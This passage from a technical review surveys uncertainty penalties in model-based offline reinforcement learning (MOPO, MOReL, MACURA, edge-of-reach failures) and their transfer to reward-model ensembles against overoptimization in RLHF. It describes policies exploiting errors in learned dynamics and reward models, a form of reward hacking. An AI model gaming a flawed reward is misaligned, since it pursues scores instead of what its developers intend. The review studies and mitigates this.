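Pan and colleagues compared M2AC with MBPO at maximum rollout lengths of 1, 4, 7 and 10 steps. The two did about equally well with single steps. With longer rollouts, MBPO's scores dropped quickly, while M2AC's held up and sometimes improved. M2AC was also more robust to random noise added to the robot's actions, although on a noisy two-legged walker its scores fell with longer rollouts too. Discarding an uncertain transition and continuing the rollout worked better than stopping there, which Pan and colleagues attribute to the greater variety of the simulated data.

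A weakness of ranking is that M2AC always trains on the best quarter of a batch, even if every transition is unreliable, and discards the rest, even if all of them are reliable. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (Frauenknecht, Eisele et al., 2024) introduces MACURA, which uses a threshold instead. A rollout ends as soon as the disagreement between members exceeds the threshold, or after ten steps. MACURA bases the threshold on the disagreement one step away from recorded states, where the model should be fairly accurate. It takes the 95th percentile of the disagreement at these first steps, averages it over all rounds of rollouts so far, and multiplies the average by a scaling factor that the user chooses.

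MACURA learned faster than MBPO and M2AC on most of the MuJoCo tasks. Part of this advantage came from exploring with random noise, which the versions of MBPO and M2AC in the main comparison did not do. Without that noise, MACURA did substantially worse on the simulated humanoid. Replacing its threshold with M2AC's ranking also reduced performance on that task, so the stopping rule seems to matter too. A threshold that was too loose led to model exploitation. One that was too strict also made learning unstable, probably because the value function overfitted to the narrow range of transitions that remained.

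### MOPO and the penalized reward

With all of these methods, the robot keeps collecting data. If the policy exploits an error in the model, the robot soon tries the overrated action in the real world, and the resulting transitions help to correct the error. Offline reinforcement learning uses only a fixed set of recorded transitions, such as past hospital treatments. The policy can't try anything new during training, so errors in the model go uncorrected and the policy can exploit them. A reward model has much the same problem when developers train it once and then optimize a language model against it.

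Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, derived an uncertainty penalty for this setting. The derivation starts with a rollout that spends its first $j$ steps in the model and all later steps in the world. Let $W_j$ be its expected return. Then $W_0$ is the policy's true return $\eta(\pi)$, and $W_\infty$ is its return in the model, $\hat\eta(\pi)$, so the gap between them is a sum of small changes:

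$$\hat\eta(\pi)-\eta(\pi)=\sum_{j=0}^{\infty}\big(W_{j+1}-W_j\big)$$

$W_{j+1}$ and $W_j$ differ in a single transition, which comes from the model in one case and from the world in the other. Afterwards both rollouts continue in the world. Let $V(s')$ be the policy's true expected return from state $s'$ onwards, $\hat T$ the model's dynamics and $T$ the real dynamics. The effect of getting that one transition from the model is

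$$G(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim\hat T(s,a)}\big[V(s')\big]-\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim T(s,a)}\big[V(s')\big]$$

Adding up these effects with the right discounts gives

$$\hat\eta(\pi)-\eta(\pi)=\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat T,\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,G(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

The average is over rollouts in the model, which is convenient because the algorithm can generate as many of those as it needs.

Nobody knows $V$, since it depends on the real dynamics. But if no reward is larger than $r_{\max}$ in size, $V$ can't be larger than $r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. It follows that

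$$|G(s,a)|\le\frac{r_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\,d(s,a)$$

where $d(s,a)$ measures how much the model's predicted distribution differs from the real one. Precisely, it is the largest difference between the two distributions' averages for any function with values between −1 and 1.

The last step assumes that there is an error bound $u(s,a)$ that is at least as large as $d(s,a)$ everywhere. Substituting it gives

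$$\eta(\pi)\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{\hat T,\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big(r(s_t,a_t)-\lambda\,u(s_t,a_t)\big)\Big],\qquad \lambda=\frac{\gamma\,r_{\max}}{1-\gamma}$$

This suggests a simple algorithm that subtracts $\lambda u$ from the reward of every simulated step, then trains as usual. The policy's penalized return never exceeds its true return, so raising the penalized return far enough must also raise the true return. The penalty is severe, however. With $\gamma=0.99$ and a maximum reward of 1, $\lambda$ is 99, so an error bound of only 0.01 cancels nearly all of the largest possible reward.

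### The penalty that MOPO actually uses

The proof requires a guaranteed upper bound on the model's error, and no one has such a bound for a neural network. In its place, MOPO uses the largest standard deviation that any ensemble member predicts:

$$u(s,a)=\max_{i}\,\|\Sigma_i(s,a)\|_F$$

Here $\Sigma_i$ contains member $i$'s predicted standard deviations for the state variables, and the double bars combine them into one number. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that this estimate has no theoretical guarantee.

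MOPO's penalty uses the members' predicted standard deviation, which measures aleatoric noise. The theory of ensembles would suggest using the disagreement between members instead. In the earlier example of five members that all predict a variance of 0.25, the penalty is the same whether their means are nearly identical or range from −1 to 3. *Deep Autoregressive Density Nets vs Neural Ensembles for Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Benechehab, Thomas and Kégl, 2024) therefore labels the penalty "max aleatory". It also notes that the standard MuJoCo tasks are deterministic, so there is no real noise to estimate and all of the model's error is epistemic.

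A network can learn to predict a large variance where it fits the training data badly, even if the environment has no noise. That probably explains some of the penalty's success. The predicted variance is unreliable away from the data, but the maximum over several ensemble members is more likely to be large there than a single member's prediction.

Yu and colleagues tested their choice of penalty by replacing it and measuring the policy's average return. Two of their tasks required the policy to go beyond its data. In one, the data came from a half-cheetah that had only run, but the policy was rewarded for jumping as well. In the other, the data came from an ant that had run straight ahead, but the policy was rewarded for running at a 30-degree angle.

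| Penalty | Half-cheetah, original task | Half-cheetah, jumping | Ant, running at an angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest predicted standard deviation | 6,406 | 4,017 | 2,531 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 6,449 | 3,577 | 2,256 |
| True model error | 6,984 | 3,819 | not available |
| None | 6,409 | −981 | 19 |

The penalty made almost no difference on the original half-cheetah task but a very large difference on the new tasks. Without it, the jumping results also varied enormously between runs. The disagreement penalty has a stronger theoretical basis, but it did slightly worse than the predicted standard deviation on both new tasks, and even penalizing the true error did no better on jumping. These results are good evidence that some penalty helps when a policy leaves its data, but little evidence for the particular formula. When the ant had to run at 60 degrees from its recorded direction,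 MOPO's policy had an average return of 841, well below the 1,954 of the best recorded run.

The size of the penalty also departs from the theory. Yu and colleagues tuned $\lambda$, using values between 0.5 and 5 on the standard benchmark with rollouts of one or five steps. They chose these settings by measuring the final policies' performance on simulated robots, which a hospital with only its old records couldn't do.

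An ensemble may not be necessary. Benechehab and colleagues kept MOPO's algorithm but replaced the ensemble with a single model that predicts the state variables one after another. Each variable has its own network, which also takes the predictions for the earlier variables as input. They report better results than with ensembles and attribute them to better calibration, meaning that the predicted uncertainties more closely match the actual errors.

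### MOReL and forbidden regions

A penalty still allows the policy to enter an uncertain region if the predicted reward is high enough. *MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) rules this out. It trains four networks and, for each state and action, computes the largest distance between any two of the networks' predictions. If the distance is below a threshold, the state-action pair counts as known and the simulation continues normally. Otherwise, the simulation moves to an artificial state called HALT, which the policy can never leave and where it receives a large negative reward at every later step.

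MOPO and MOReL would treat a short cut through unfamiliar states differently. Under MOPO, a robot could accept a few penalized steps, return to familiar states, and keep most of its reward. Under MOReL, the first step into an unknown state ends the episode. That makes the policy's behavior easier to predict, but it also makes the threshold for counting a state as unknown very important.

The cost of this rule depends on how soon the best policy would enter an unknown region. With unlimited data of the same kind and perfect planning, Kidambi and colleagues show that MOReL's loss compared with the best policy is at most

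$$\frac{2R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{\,T}\big]$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward and $T$ is the number of steps before the best policy first does something unknown. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a maximum reward of 1, the bound is about 1.3 if that happens after 500 steps and about 181 if it happens after 10.

In the MOReL experiments, planning in the learned model without any safeguard worked quite well at first. On three of the four robots, though, performance fell after a few hundred rounds of policy improvement, much as the gold score falls in Gao and colleagues' reward-model experiments. With MOReL, performance rose almost steadily, and the return in the pessimistic simulation never went far above the real return.

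Stopping a rollout can have the same effect as a penalty, depending on what reward the policy receives afterwards. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that ending a simulated episode at an unknown state, with zero reward from then on, is equivalent to planning in a world like MOReL's with a milder punishment. This discourages the policy only if it could otherwise have earned a positive reward. If every step has a negative reward, as in a task where the robot should finish quickly, an early end with zero reward is attractive. MACURA's stopping rule doesn't punish the policy in this way, because the value function still estimates the reward after the last step.

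The same idea can also protect a robot while it is still learning. In their later paper on model uncertainty, Frauenknecht and colleagues train a second policy as a safety filter. The filter changes any action that would eventually lead to a failure or into a region where the model's predictions are uncertain. It reduced failures during learning about 100-fold compared with methods that only limit the expected number of failures. As the robot collects data, the uncertain region shrinks and the filter intervenes less.

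### Why pessimism needs data on only one good policy

MOPO and MOReL both judge a policy by a low but plausible estimate of its return. The main theoretical argument for this pessimism concerns coverage, which is how well the data represent the situations a policy would produce.

Let $e(\pi)$ be the total penalty that a policy $\pi$ accumulates in the model. If the error bound is valid, the policy's true return and its return in the model differ by at most $e(\pi)$. Now let $\hat\pi$ be the policy with the highest penalized return, and compare it with any other policy $\pi$:

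$$\eta(\hat\pi)\;\ge\;\hat\eta(\hat\pi)-e(\hat\pi)\;\ge\;\hat\eta(\pi)-e(\pi)\;\ge\;\eta(\pi)-2e(\pi)$$

The first inequality holds because the penalized return is never higher than the true one. The second holds because $\hat\pi$ has the highest penalized return, and the third because the model's return for $\pi$ is wrong by at most $e(\pi)$. Yu and colleagues prove this guarantee for MOPO. The only uncertainty in the final expression is that of the comparison policy $\pi$. So if the data cover one good policy well, the algorithm will find a policy that is nearly as good, however poorly the data cover the others.

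Without the penalty, the same reasoning gives

$$\eta(\hat\pi)\;\ge\;\eta(\pi)-e(\pi)-e(\hat\pi)$$

where $\hat\pi$ is now the policy with the highest unpenalized return. The extra term is the uncertainty of whichever policy the optimizer happens to choose, and optimizers tend to choose policies that the model overrates. To keep this term small, the data would have to cover every policy that the optimizer might pick.

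A choice among 100 options illustrates the difference. One option is worth 0.6, and there is enough data to estimate its value to within 0.05. The other 99 are worth 0.3 each, but they have so little data that their estimates can be off by as much as 0.5. Choosing the highest estimate may well select an option estimated at 0.8 but worth only 0.3. If the chooser instead subtracts the maximum possible error from each estimate, the good option scores at least 0.5 and the others score at most 0.3. Adding another thousand poor options wouldn't change this, as long as the error bounds hold for all of them.

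A lower confidence bound is an estimate minus its possible error. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) compares MOPO's penalty to VI-LCB, a method based on such bounds, and groups MOReL with methods that divide states and actions into known and unknown.

Pessimism can't replace missing data about good behavior. If the option worth 0.6 had been among the poorly measured ones, the chooser might have settled for something worse. Kidambi and colleagues prove that this loss is largely unavoidable in the worst case, where no algorithm that learns only from the recorded data can do much better than MOReL. They also trained MOReL on two datasets of equal size, one from a partly trained policy and one from a random policy. On Ant, the average return was 3,663 with the first and 1,001 with the second.

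The argument also depends on a valid error bound. If $u$ is too small for some bad policy, the first inequality can fail for that policy, and the optimizer may choose it. Deriving the bound for a reward model trained on preferences is a different statistical problem, because the bound would have to come from comparisons between responses.

### Pessimism without an uncertainty estimate

Because reliable estimates of model error are hard to get, some researchers build in pessimism without them. COMBO, which *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes as an extension of MOPO, applies this pessimism to the value function. Training lowers the estimated values of states and actions from simulated rollouts and raises those of recorded ones. These effects roughly cancel where the simulation resembles the data, and the values end up lower where it doesn't.

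RAMBO changes the dynamics model itself. It trains the policy and the model adversarially, updating the policy to raise its return and the model to lower that return while still fitting the recorded transitions. The model's predictions can change little where data are plentiful, but elsewhere it can predict bad outcomes, so the policy learns to do well even if unfamiliar regions turn out badly. This is close to judging a policy by the worst model consistent with the data, so it resembles the proposal to apply pessimism to whole reward functions.

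Most comparisons use D4RL, a collection of recorded runs from simulated robots. Its standard locomotion test has 12 datasets, covering three robots and four kinds of data, from random motion to a mixture that includes expert runs. A score of 0 corresponds to a random policy and 100 to an expert. *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Sims, Lu and colleagues, 2024) lists results for many methods on these datasets. Averaged over all 12, COMBO scores 67, RAMBO 68 and MOPO 70, compared with 36 for imitating the recorded actions. MOBILE, a newer method with an uncertainty penalty, scores 80. EDAC, which has no dynamics model and takes the lowest estimate from several value functions, scores 76.

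The methods' relative scores vary widely across the datasets in these averages. On one hopper dataset COMBO scores 97 and MOPO 63, while on one two-legged walker dataset COMBO scores 56 and MOPO 86. Scores from different papers are also hard to compare. MOPO's average was about 37 in its original paper, and MOReL's average of 64 comes from a comparison that used those older MOPO results. The later scores are for a newer version of the datasets and probably also reflect different tuning. The ranking of these methods is therefore much less certain than the finding that they all greatly outperform imitation.

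### Failure with a perfect model

Sims and colleagues replaced the learned model with the simulator's true dynamics and left everything else unchanged. Uncertainty was then zero everywhere, so the penalties vanished and the penalty-based methods became the same algorithm, which failed badly on most of the datasets. If penalties work because they protect the policy from model errors, they should become less necessary as the model gets more accurate, and a perfect model should be ideal.

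| Dataset | MOBILE, learned model | Any penalty method, true dynamics | RAVL, learned model | RAVL, true dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah, mixed | 71.7 | 72.2 | 74.9 | 77.3 |
| Hopper, medium | 106.6 | 17.2 | 90.6 | 101.6 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 112.6 | 6.1 | 110.1 | 107.2 |
| Walker, medium | 87.7 | 7.2 | 86.3 | 101.2 |

Short rollouts combined with bootstrapping cause this. For example, a robot might move along a corridor of numbered positions, one position per step. The recorded data cover positions 0 to 10, and each rollout lasts five steps. From position 10, the robot can reach position 14 in four steps and then try an action there, so training can correct the value of position 14. It can reach position 15 only on the last step, so no rollout continues from there and training never corrects that position's estimated value. The value of moving from 14 to 15 still depends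 on that estimate.

Sims and colleagues call such positions edge-of-reach states. If the value network mistakenly assigns position 15 a value of 1,000, bootstrapping passes this error back to position 14, then to 13, and so on through the corridor. The policy learns to head for position 15, and the estimated values can keep growing without limit. In a small test environment with true dynamics, the researchers eliminated the same failure by inserting correct values for edge-of-reach states alone, which made up 0.4% of the states seen in training.

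They also checked whether model errors could explain the exploding values in the ordinary setup with a learned model. For errors to be the cause, the model would have had to predict rewards of around 100 million, but its predicted rewards stayed below 10 and were no higher than the true ones.

This changes the interpretation of the earlier successes. Uncertainty penalties are usually largest far from the data, where edge-of-reach states also tend to be. The penalties therefore kept the policy away from states with untrained values, whether or not the dynamics model was wrong there. Sims and colleagues found that the penalties correlated with disagreement among value functions. Their method, RAVL, trains several value functions and uses the lowest estimate for the next state, with no penalty for model uncertainty. It works with both learned and true dynamics, and it averages 77 on the full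 benchmark, close to MOBILE's 80.

MOPO's experiment with different penalties fits this explanation too. The true model error is also likely to be larger far from the data, so its success as a penalty doesn't show which problem it solved. However, Sims and colleagues point out that learned models are very accurate on these benchmarks, and model errors may matter much more elsewhere. Their explanation also applies mainly to methods with short rollouts. MOReL was designed for longer ones, as *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* notes, so it may be less affected.

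The result weakens one argument for using penalties on reward models. A reward model normally scores a complete response, so there are no shortened rollouts and no edge-of-reach states. Penalties may have helped in robotics partly by solving a problem that language-model training doesn't have. Robotics benchmark scores therefore don't show that a penalty will correct errors in a learned reward.

### Averaging instead of pessimism

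More recently, some researchers have questioned whether pessimism is the right principle even in robotics. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) develops an alternative called NEUBAY, which combines an ensemble of dynamics models with long rollouts and a policy with memory. NEUBAY follows the Bayesian approach of seeking a policy that does well on average over all the models that remain plausible. The paper includes a proof that this approach has an advantage over pessimism on some problems.

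Suppose a robot has 100 steps. A familiar action earns 0.5 each time. An unfamiliar action earns 1 each time according to half of the plausible models, and nothing according to the other half. A pessimistic policy always takes the familiar action and earns 50. A policy with memory can try the unfamiliar action once, continue if it earns 1, and switch to the familiar one if it doesn't. It earns 100 in the first case and 49.5 in the second, or about 75 on average. The pessimistic policy gives up an expected gain of about 25 to avoid a possible loss of 0.5.

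The advantage depends on whether the policy can recover from a bad first try. If the unfamiliar action could break the robot, one attempt might reduce the total reward by far more than 0.5. The policy also needs to observe the result and have time to use it. With only one step, the two actions have the same average reward, and there is nothing to gain from experimenting. A language model that writes a single response for a single score has only one step. Averaging also requires at least one of the plausible models to be close to the truth, which isn't the case when all members of an ensemble make the same mistake.

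## The case that the methods carry over to reward models

The argument for pessimism doesn't depend on what the learned model predicts. It needs an estimate, a bound on the estimate's error, and an optimizer that would otherwise exploit that error. For reward models the mathematics is even simpler than in robotics. Let $r(x,y)$ be the true reward of a response and $\hat r(x,y)$ the learned one, and let $u(x,y)$ be at least as large as the gap between them for every response. Every policy then satisfies

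$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\hat r-u]$$

If $\hat\pi$ is the policy with the highest value on the right, the three steps that gave MOPO its guarantee show that, for any other policy $\pi$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[r]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]-2\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[u]$$

Good data on one good way of responding are therefore enough to find a policy that performs nearly as well. MOPO's large multiplier on the error bound also disappears, because each response gets a single score and has no later steps for an error to affect.

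As in robotics, nobody has a guaranteed bound $u$ for a neural network, so supporters of the transfer use an estimate instead, usually the disagreement among several reward models. The robotics benchmarks can't show whether this estimate works for reward models, so the evidence has to come from language models.

### Three ways to combine several reward models

Coste and colleagues train $k$ reward models $R_1,\dots,R_k$ on the same comparisons and consider three rules for turning their scores into one. Mean optimization uses the average:

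$$R_{\text{mean}}(x,y)=\frac1k\sum_i R_i(x,y)$$

Worst-case optimization uses the lowest score:

$$R_{\text{WCO}}(x,y)=\min_i R_i(x,y)$$

Uncertainty-weighted optimization subtracts a multiple of the variance between the members' scores from the average:

$$R_{\text{UWO}}(x,y)=R_{\text{mean}}(x,y)-\lambda\,\frac1k\sum_i\big(R_i(x,y)-R_{\text{mean}}(x,y)\big)^2$$

The last of these rules, uncertainty-weighted optimization, comes from offline reinforcement learning, and the paper cites MOPO for it. The rule follows MOPO only loosely. MOPO's penalty used a predicted standard deviation, which an ordinary reward model doesn't provide, so uncertainty-weighted optimization uses ensemble disagreement instead.

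Here is how the rules treat two invented responses, with five reward models and $\lambda=0.5$:

| | Familiar response | Strange response |
|---|---|---|
| Members' scores | 1.8, 2.1, 2.0, 1.9, 2.2 | 4.5, 1.0, 3.5, 0.5, 3.0 |
| Mean | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Worst case | 1.8 | 0.5 |
| Uncertainty-weighted | 1.99 | 1.35 |

A policy trained on the first reward model alone would learn to favor the strange response, which scores 4.5. Averaging shrinks that response's apparent advantage but doesn't remove it. Coste and colleagues don't count the mean as a conservative rule, because one member that badly overrates a response can still pull the average up. Both other rules score the familiar response higher.

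Worst-case optimization prevents exploitation as long as at least one member doesn't overrate the response, and it has no setting to tune. But a single member that underrates a good response is enough to give it a low score. Uncertainty-weighted optimization is more moderate, but someone has to choose $\lambda$, and the right value depends on the scale of the scores, because doubling every score doubles the mean and quadruples the variance.

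### The experiment with five reward models

Coste and colleagues rebuilt Gao and colleagues' gold-model experiment with public models and data. They fine-tuned a policy with 1.4 billion parameters on 10,000 instruction-following demonstrations, then used it to generate two responses to each of 46,000 instructions. A reward model with 7 billion parameters, which other researchers had trained on human preferences, served as the gold model and labeled the better response in each pair. In a second version of the data, they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between human annotators.

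The ensemble consisted of five reward models that started from the same pretrained language model and were trained with the same settings on all the comparisons, without bootstrapping. Each had a different random seed, which determined the starting weights of the final scoring layer and the order of the training examples. On held-out comparisons, the reward models' rankings matched the labels 60 to 75% of the time.

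For best-of-$n$ sampling, the researchers drew up to 12,500 responses per prompt, which corresponds to a divergence of 8.4 from the starting policy. Generating and scoring that many responses to 1,000 prompts took about 700 hours on a high-end graphics processor. With reward models of 44 million parameters, the ensembles' final gold score was about 30% higher than the average single reward model's when the labels were clean, and about 75% higher when they were noisy. Worst-case and uncertainty-weighted optimization showed no overoptimization, but optimizing the ensemble's mean reward led to overoptimization when the labels were noisy.

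All three rules, including the mean, showed these gains, so part of the benefit came from averaging out random errors rather than from pessimism. The clearest sign that pessimism also helped is that only the mean declined under noisy labels.

Overoptimization was harder to prevent with PPO. Without a KL penalty, the two pessimistic rules reduced it but didn't eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 eliminated it with no notable loss of gold score. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, and the policy then improved much less. In the exact solution of the training objective, one extra unit of reward multiplies a response's relative probability by about 150 at a coefficient of 0.2, and by $e^{100}$ at 0.01. The KL penalty barely restrains the policy at the lower value, so most of the protection must have come from the pessimistic reward, together with the limit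 of 3,000 training steps.

The disagreement between members also changed as the theory predicts. With noisy labels, it grew about 2.5-fold during PPO when the policy maximized the mean reward, so the policy was moving towards responses on which the reward models differed. It grew by only about 20% under uncertainty-weighted optimization with $\lambda=0.1$.

The results didn't depend much on the settings. Ensembles of four did noticeably better than ensembles of three, a fifth member added little, and most reasonable values of $\lambda$ worked. Larger reward models and more data raised the gold score, and ensembles raised it further. But this 2023 study used small reward models, with at most 1.3 billion parameters. The judge was another neural network, and the noise came from flipping labels at random, whereas real annotators tend to make the same mistakes. Coste and colleagues called for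 tests with larger models, other datasets, and reward models that developers retrain on new comparisons as the policy changes.

### Cheaper estimates of uncertainty

Five dynamics models for a simulated robot fit easily on one computer. Reward models are much larger because they are language models, and PPO has to keep the whole ensemble in memory along with the policy. Banerjee and Gopalan (2024), in *Towards Reliable Alignment*, trained ten reward models of only 2 billion parameters each and needed about 90 gigabytes to store them. Most later work is therefore about getting the same uncertainty signal with less memory.

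One option is for the reward models to share nearly all their parameters. In a reward model, a large network called the backbone turns the prompt and response into a list of numbers called an embedding, and a small head turns the embedding into a score. If the backbone has $M$ parameters and each head has $L$, then $k$ separate reward models need $k(M+L)$ parameters, while $k$ heads on one backbone need $M+kL$. For three reward models with 7 billion parameters each, sharing the backbone reduces the total from 21 billion to slightly over 7 billion.

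Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, put three linear heads on one 1.3-billion-parameter backbone and used the lowest of the three scores. They ran PPO long enough for a policy trained with a single reward model to clearly overoptimize. Using the three heads prevented much of the decline from overoptimization and reached a gold score similar to that of three separate reward models. The shared-backbone model also needed one pass over the training data, compared with three for each separate model.

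Heads that share a backbone can differ only to a limited extent, because none of them can use information the backbone fails to represent. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) lets each ensemble member change the backbone slightly while adding few new parameters. It keeps each pretrained weight matrix $W$ fixed and adds a correction $BA$, the product of two thin matrices.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble*, compared these designs using a 7-billion-parameter policy and GPT-4 as the judge. Every kind of ensemble beat a single reward model. With best-of-$n$, the LoRA ensemble did as well as three separate reward models. With PPO, three separate models were too large to load, and the LoRA ensemble did better than the shared-backbone ensemble. On a second benchmark, however, the difference between those two (4.35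 against 4.20) was about the size of the uncertainty in the scores.

They also tried a pessimistic rule, the mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation, and found that it did about as well as the plain mean. This counts against the claim that pessimism matters, but a likely explanation is that they optimized less. They stopped at 200 draws, a divergence of 4.3, which is about half of what Coste and colleagues reached, and at about 300 steps of PPO. If the policy hasn't yet reached the responses with large errors, penalizing them has little effect.

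### UP-RLHF

Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) make the most explicit case for the transfer in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*. They treat training on human feedback as learning from a fixed dataset, and name MOPO and MOReL among the inspirations for their method, UP-RLHF.

The argument starts from a weakness of the KL penalty, which is never negative on average but can be negative for a single response. For example, the starting policy might write a poor response once in 1,000 attempts and the new policy once in 2,000. If the new policy samples that response during training, the penalty term raises its reward by $\beta\log 2$, or about $0.69\beta$. If the reward model also overrates the response, nothing in the objective corrects for this. A penalty on uncertainty would lower the response's reward, provided that the reward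 models disagree about it.

LoRA ensembles don't automatically disagree enough, because each member learns only a small change to the same network. Zhai and colleagues therefore stack the members' $A$ matrices and add a term to the training loss that rewards a large nuclear norm, the sum of the stacked matrix's singular values. This norm is larger when the members' changes point in different directions. During policy training, Zhai and colleagues measure the standard deviation of the members' scores relative to its average over earlier samples, and subtract a multiple of the result from the reward. They keep the KL penalty as a separate term.

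The extra diversity made uncertainty a better warning of overoptimization. With an ordinary LoRA ensemble, uncertainty rose quickly as the policy began to move and then leveled off, so it hardly distinguished good responses from those of an overoptimized policy. With the diverse ensemble, uncertainty kept rising as training continued. For reward models built on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, accuracy on held-out comparisons was 68.5% for one fully trained model, 71% for an ordinary LoRA ensemble and 72% for the diverse one. With a much smaller base model, the three accuracies were within half a percentage point of one another.

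For a summarization task, the researchers then trained policies with and without the penalty, using the same diverse ensemble and four random seeds. Without the penalty, policies maximized the ensemble's mean score and clearly overoptimized. With it, the decline from overoptimization disappeared. Averaging can't explain the improvement, because both sets of policies used the same ensemble. UP-RLHF also did better on a second task, question answering with Llama 2, but this evidence is weaker because the gold model had only 3 billion parameters, fewer than the reward model it was used to evaluate.

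Zhai and colleagues warn that the penalty can also keep the policy from producing good responses that are only slightly unusual, because the reward models may disagree about those as well.

### Uncertainty from a single reward model

Some methods estimate uncertainty without an ensemble. Dropout switches off a random selection of a network's internal values, usually during training to prevent overfitting. If it stays on afterwards, each random selection gives a slightly different score, and the spread of these scores can replace ensemble disagreement. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for comparing uncertainty estimates, includes a version that applies dropout just before the last layer of a language model trained directly on comparisons.

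A Bayesian linear head is cheaper still. It keeps the backbone fixed and scores a response by $r=\theta^\top z$, where $z$ is the embedding and $\theta$ the head's weights. Before seeing any comparisons, it assumes that the weights follow a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and variance $1/\lambda$. (This $\lambda$ has nothing to do with the penalty weight.) The comparisons narrow the distribution, and a standard approximation, the Laplace approximation, treats the result as another Gaussian, whose inverse covariance is

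$$H=\lambda I+\sum_{i} w_i\,(z_i^{+}-z_i^{-})(z_i^{+}-z_i^{-})^\top$$

Here $z_i^+$ and $z_i^-$ are the embeddings of the chosen and rejected responses in comparison $i$. The weight $w_i$ is the slope of the logistic function at their predicted difference in reward, which is largest, at 0.25, when the two rewards are equal. The standard deviation of a new response's score is

$$u(x,y)=\sqrt{z^\top H^{-1}z}$$

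This plays the same role as the variance formula in PILCO. If there are two features, $\lambda=1$, and 400 comparisons in which the responses have nearly equal rewards and differ by one unit in the first feature but not in the second, then $H$ is 101 for the first feature and 1 for the second. The uncertainty is about 0.1 for a response with one unit of the first feature, but for one unit of the second it is still 1, its value before any data.

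Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, use a similar formula and report that it tracked the gap between the learned and true rewards in tests where the true reward was known. However, their matrix adds up the embeddings of individual responses instead of the differences within each pair, which can matter a great deal. If every response in the example has one unit of the second feature, say because all of them are polite, their matrix gives politeness a low uncertainty of about 0.05, up to a constant factor. But the comparisons contain no information about how much politeness is worth, and only the version with differences reflects that.

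Either version needs one pass through the reward model and one multiplication by a matrix that the developers can compute in advance. However, the head's uncertainty estimate can only reflect features that the backbone represents. No method was consistently best in the *RewardUQ* comparison, and the choice of underlying language model mattered more than the choice of method.

### One formula behind the three rules

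The aggregation rules began as heuristics. Hahami and colleagues showed in 2026 that a single formula produces all of them. They replace the single score with a probability distribution $p(r\mid x,y)$ over the possible rewards of a response, such as the scores of an ensemble's members with equal weight. They then imagine an adversary who may replace $p$ with another distribution $Q$ to make the response look bad, but who pays a price for moving away from $p$. The effective reward is the lowest total the adversary can reach:

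$$\tilde r(x,y)=\min_{Q}\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{Q}[r]+\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,p)\Big\}$$

The solution uses the same trick as the exact solution of the KL-penalized training objective. Define

$$Q^{*}(r)=\frac{p(r)\,e^{-r/\beta}}{C},\qquad C=\mathbb{E}_{p}\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big]$$

Writing out the divergence between $Q$ and $Q^*$ shows that the expression in braces equals $\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,Q^{*})-\beta\log C$. The adversary therefore does best by choosing $Q^*$, and what remains is

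$$\tilde r(x,y)=-\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{p}\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big]$$

A very large $\beta$ makes it too expensive for the adversary to change anything, and the effective reward is the mean. As $\beta$ shrinks towards zero, changes become free, the adversary puts all the weight on the lowest score, and the formula turns into worst-case optimization. If $p$ is a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, then $\mathbb{E}_p[e^{-r/\beta}]=\exp(-\mu/\beta+\sigma^2/2\beta^2)$, and the effective reward is exactly

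$$\tilde r=\mu-\frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}$$

This is uncertainty-weighted optimization with $\lambda=1/(2\beta)$.

Hahami and colleagues illustrate the difference between the exact formula and the Gaussian rule with ten reward models, eight of which like a suspect response while two flag it. Let the eight score it 2 and the two score it −3. The mean is 1, the variance is 4 and the minimum is −3. (Dividing by nine instead of ten, as they do when estimating from a sample, would make the variance 4.44.)

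| $\beta$ | Exact pessimistic reward | Gaussian rule | Exact optimistic reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 1.18 |
| 1 | −1.42 | −1.00 | 1.78 |
| 0.25 | −2.60 | −7.00 | 1.94 |

At $\beta=10$ the two pessimistic values nearly agree. At $\beta=1$ the adversary has raised the combined weight of the two critics from 20% to 97%. The Gaussian rule isn't pessimistic enough here because it doesn't account for the skew in the scores, but adding a correction for the skew overshoots to −3. At $\beta=0.25$ the Gaussian rule gives −7, far below the score of any member. No weighting of the ten scores could produce that value, and the exact formula can never fall below the lowest score.

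The derivation also suggests a way to choose $\lambda$ without tuning, by using the KL coefficient from policy training as $\beta$. For the KL coefficient of 0.01 that worked for Coste and colleagues, this gives $\lambda=50$, but they got good results with $\lambda=0.1$. A $\lambda$ of 0.1 corresponds to $\beta=5$, a fairly weak adversary, for which the exact formula and the Gaussian rule give similar answers in the example (0.52 and 0.60). Hahami and colleagues acknowledge that the two coefficients serve different purposes and needn't be equal, but if they aren't, someone still has to tune the degree of pessimism.

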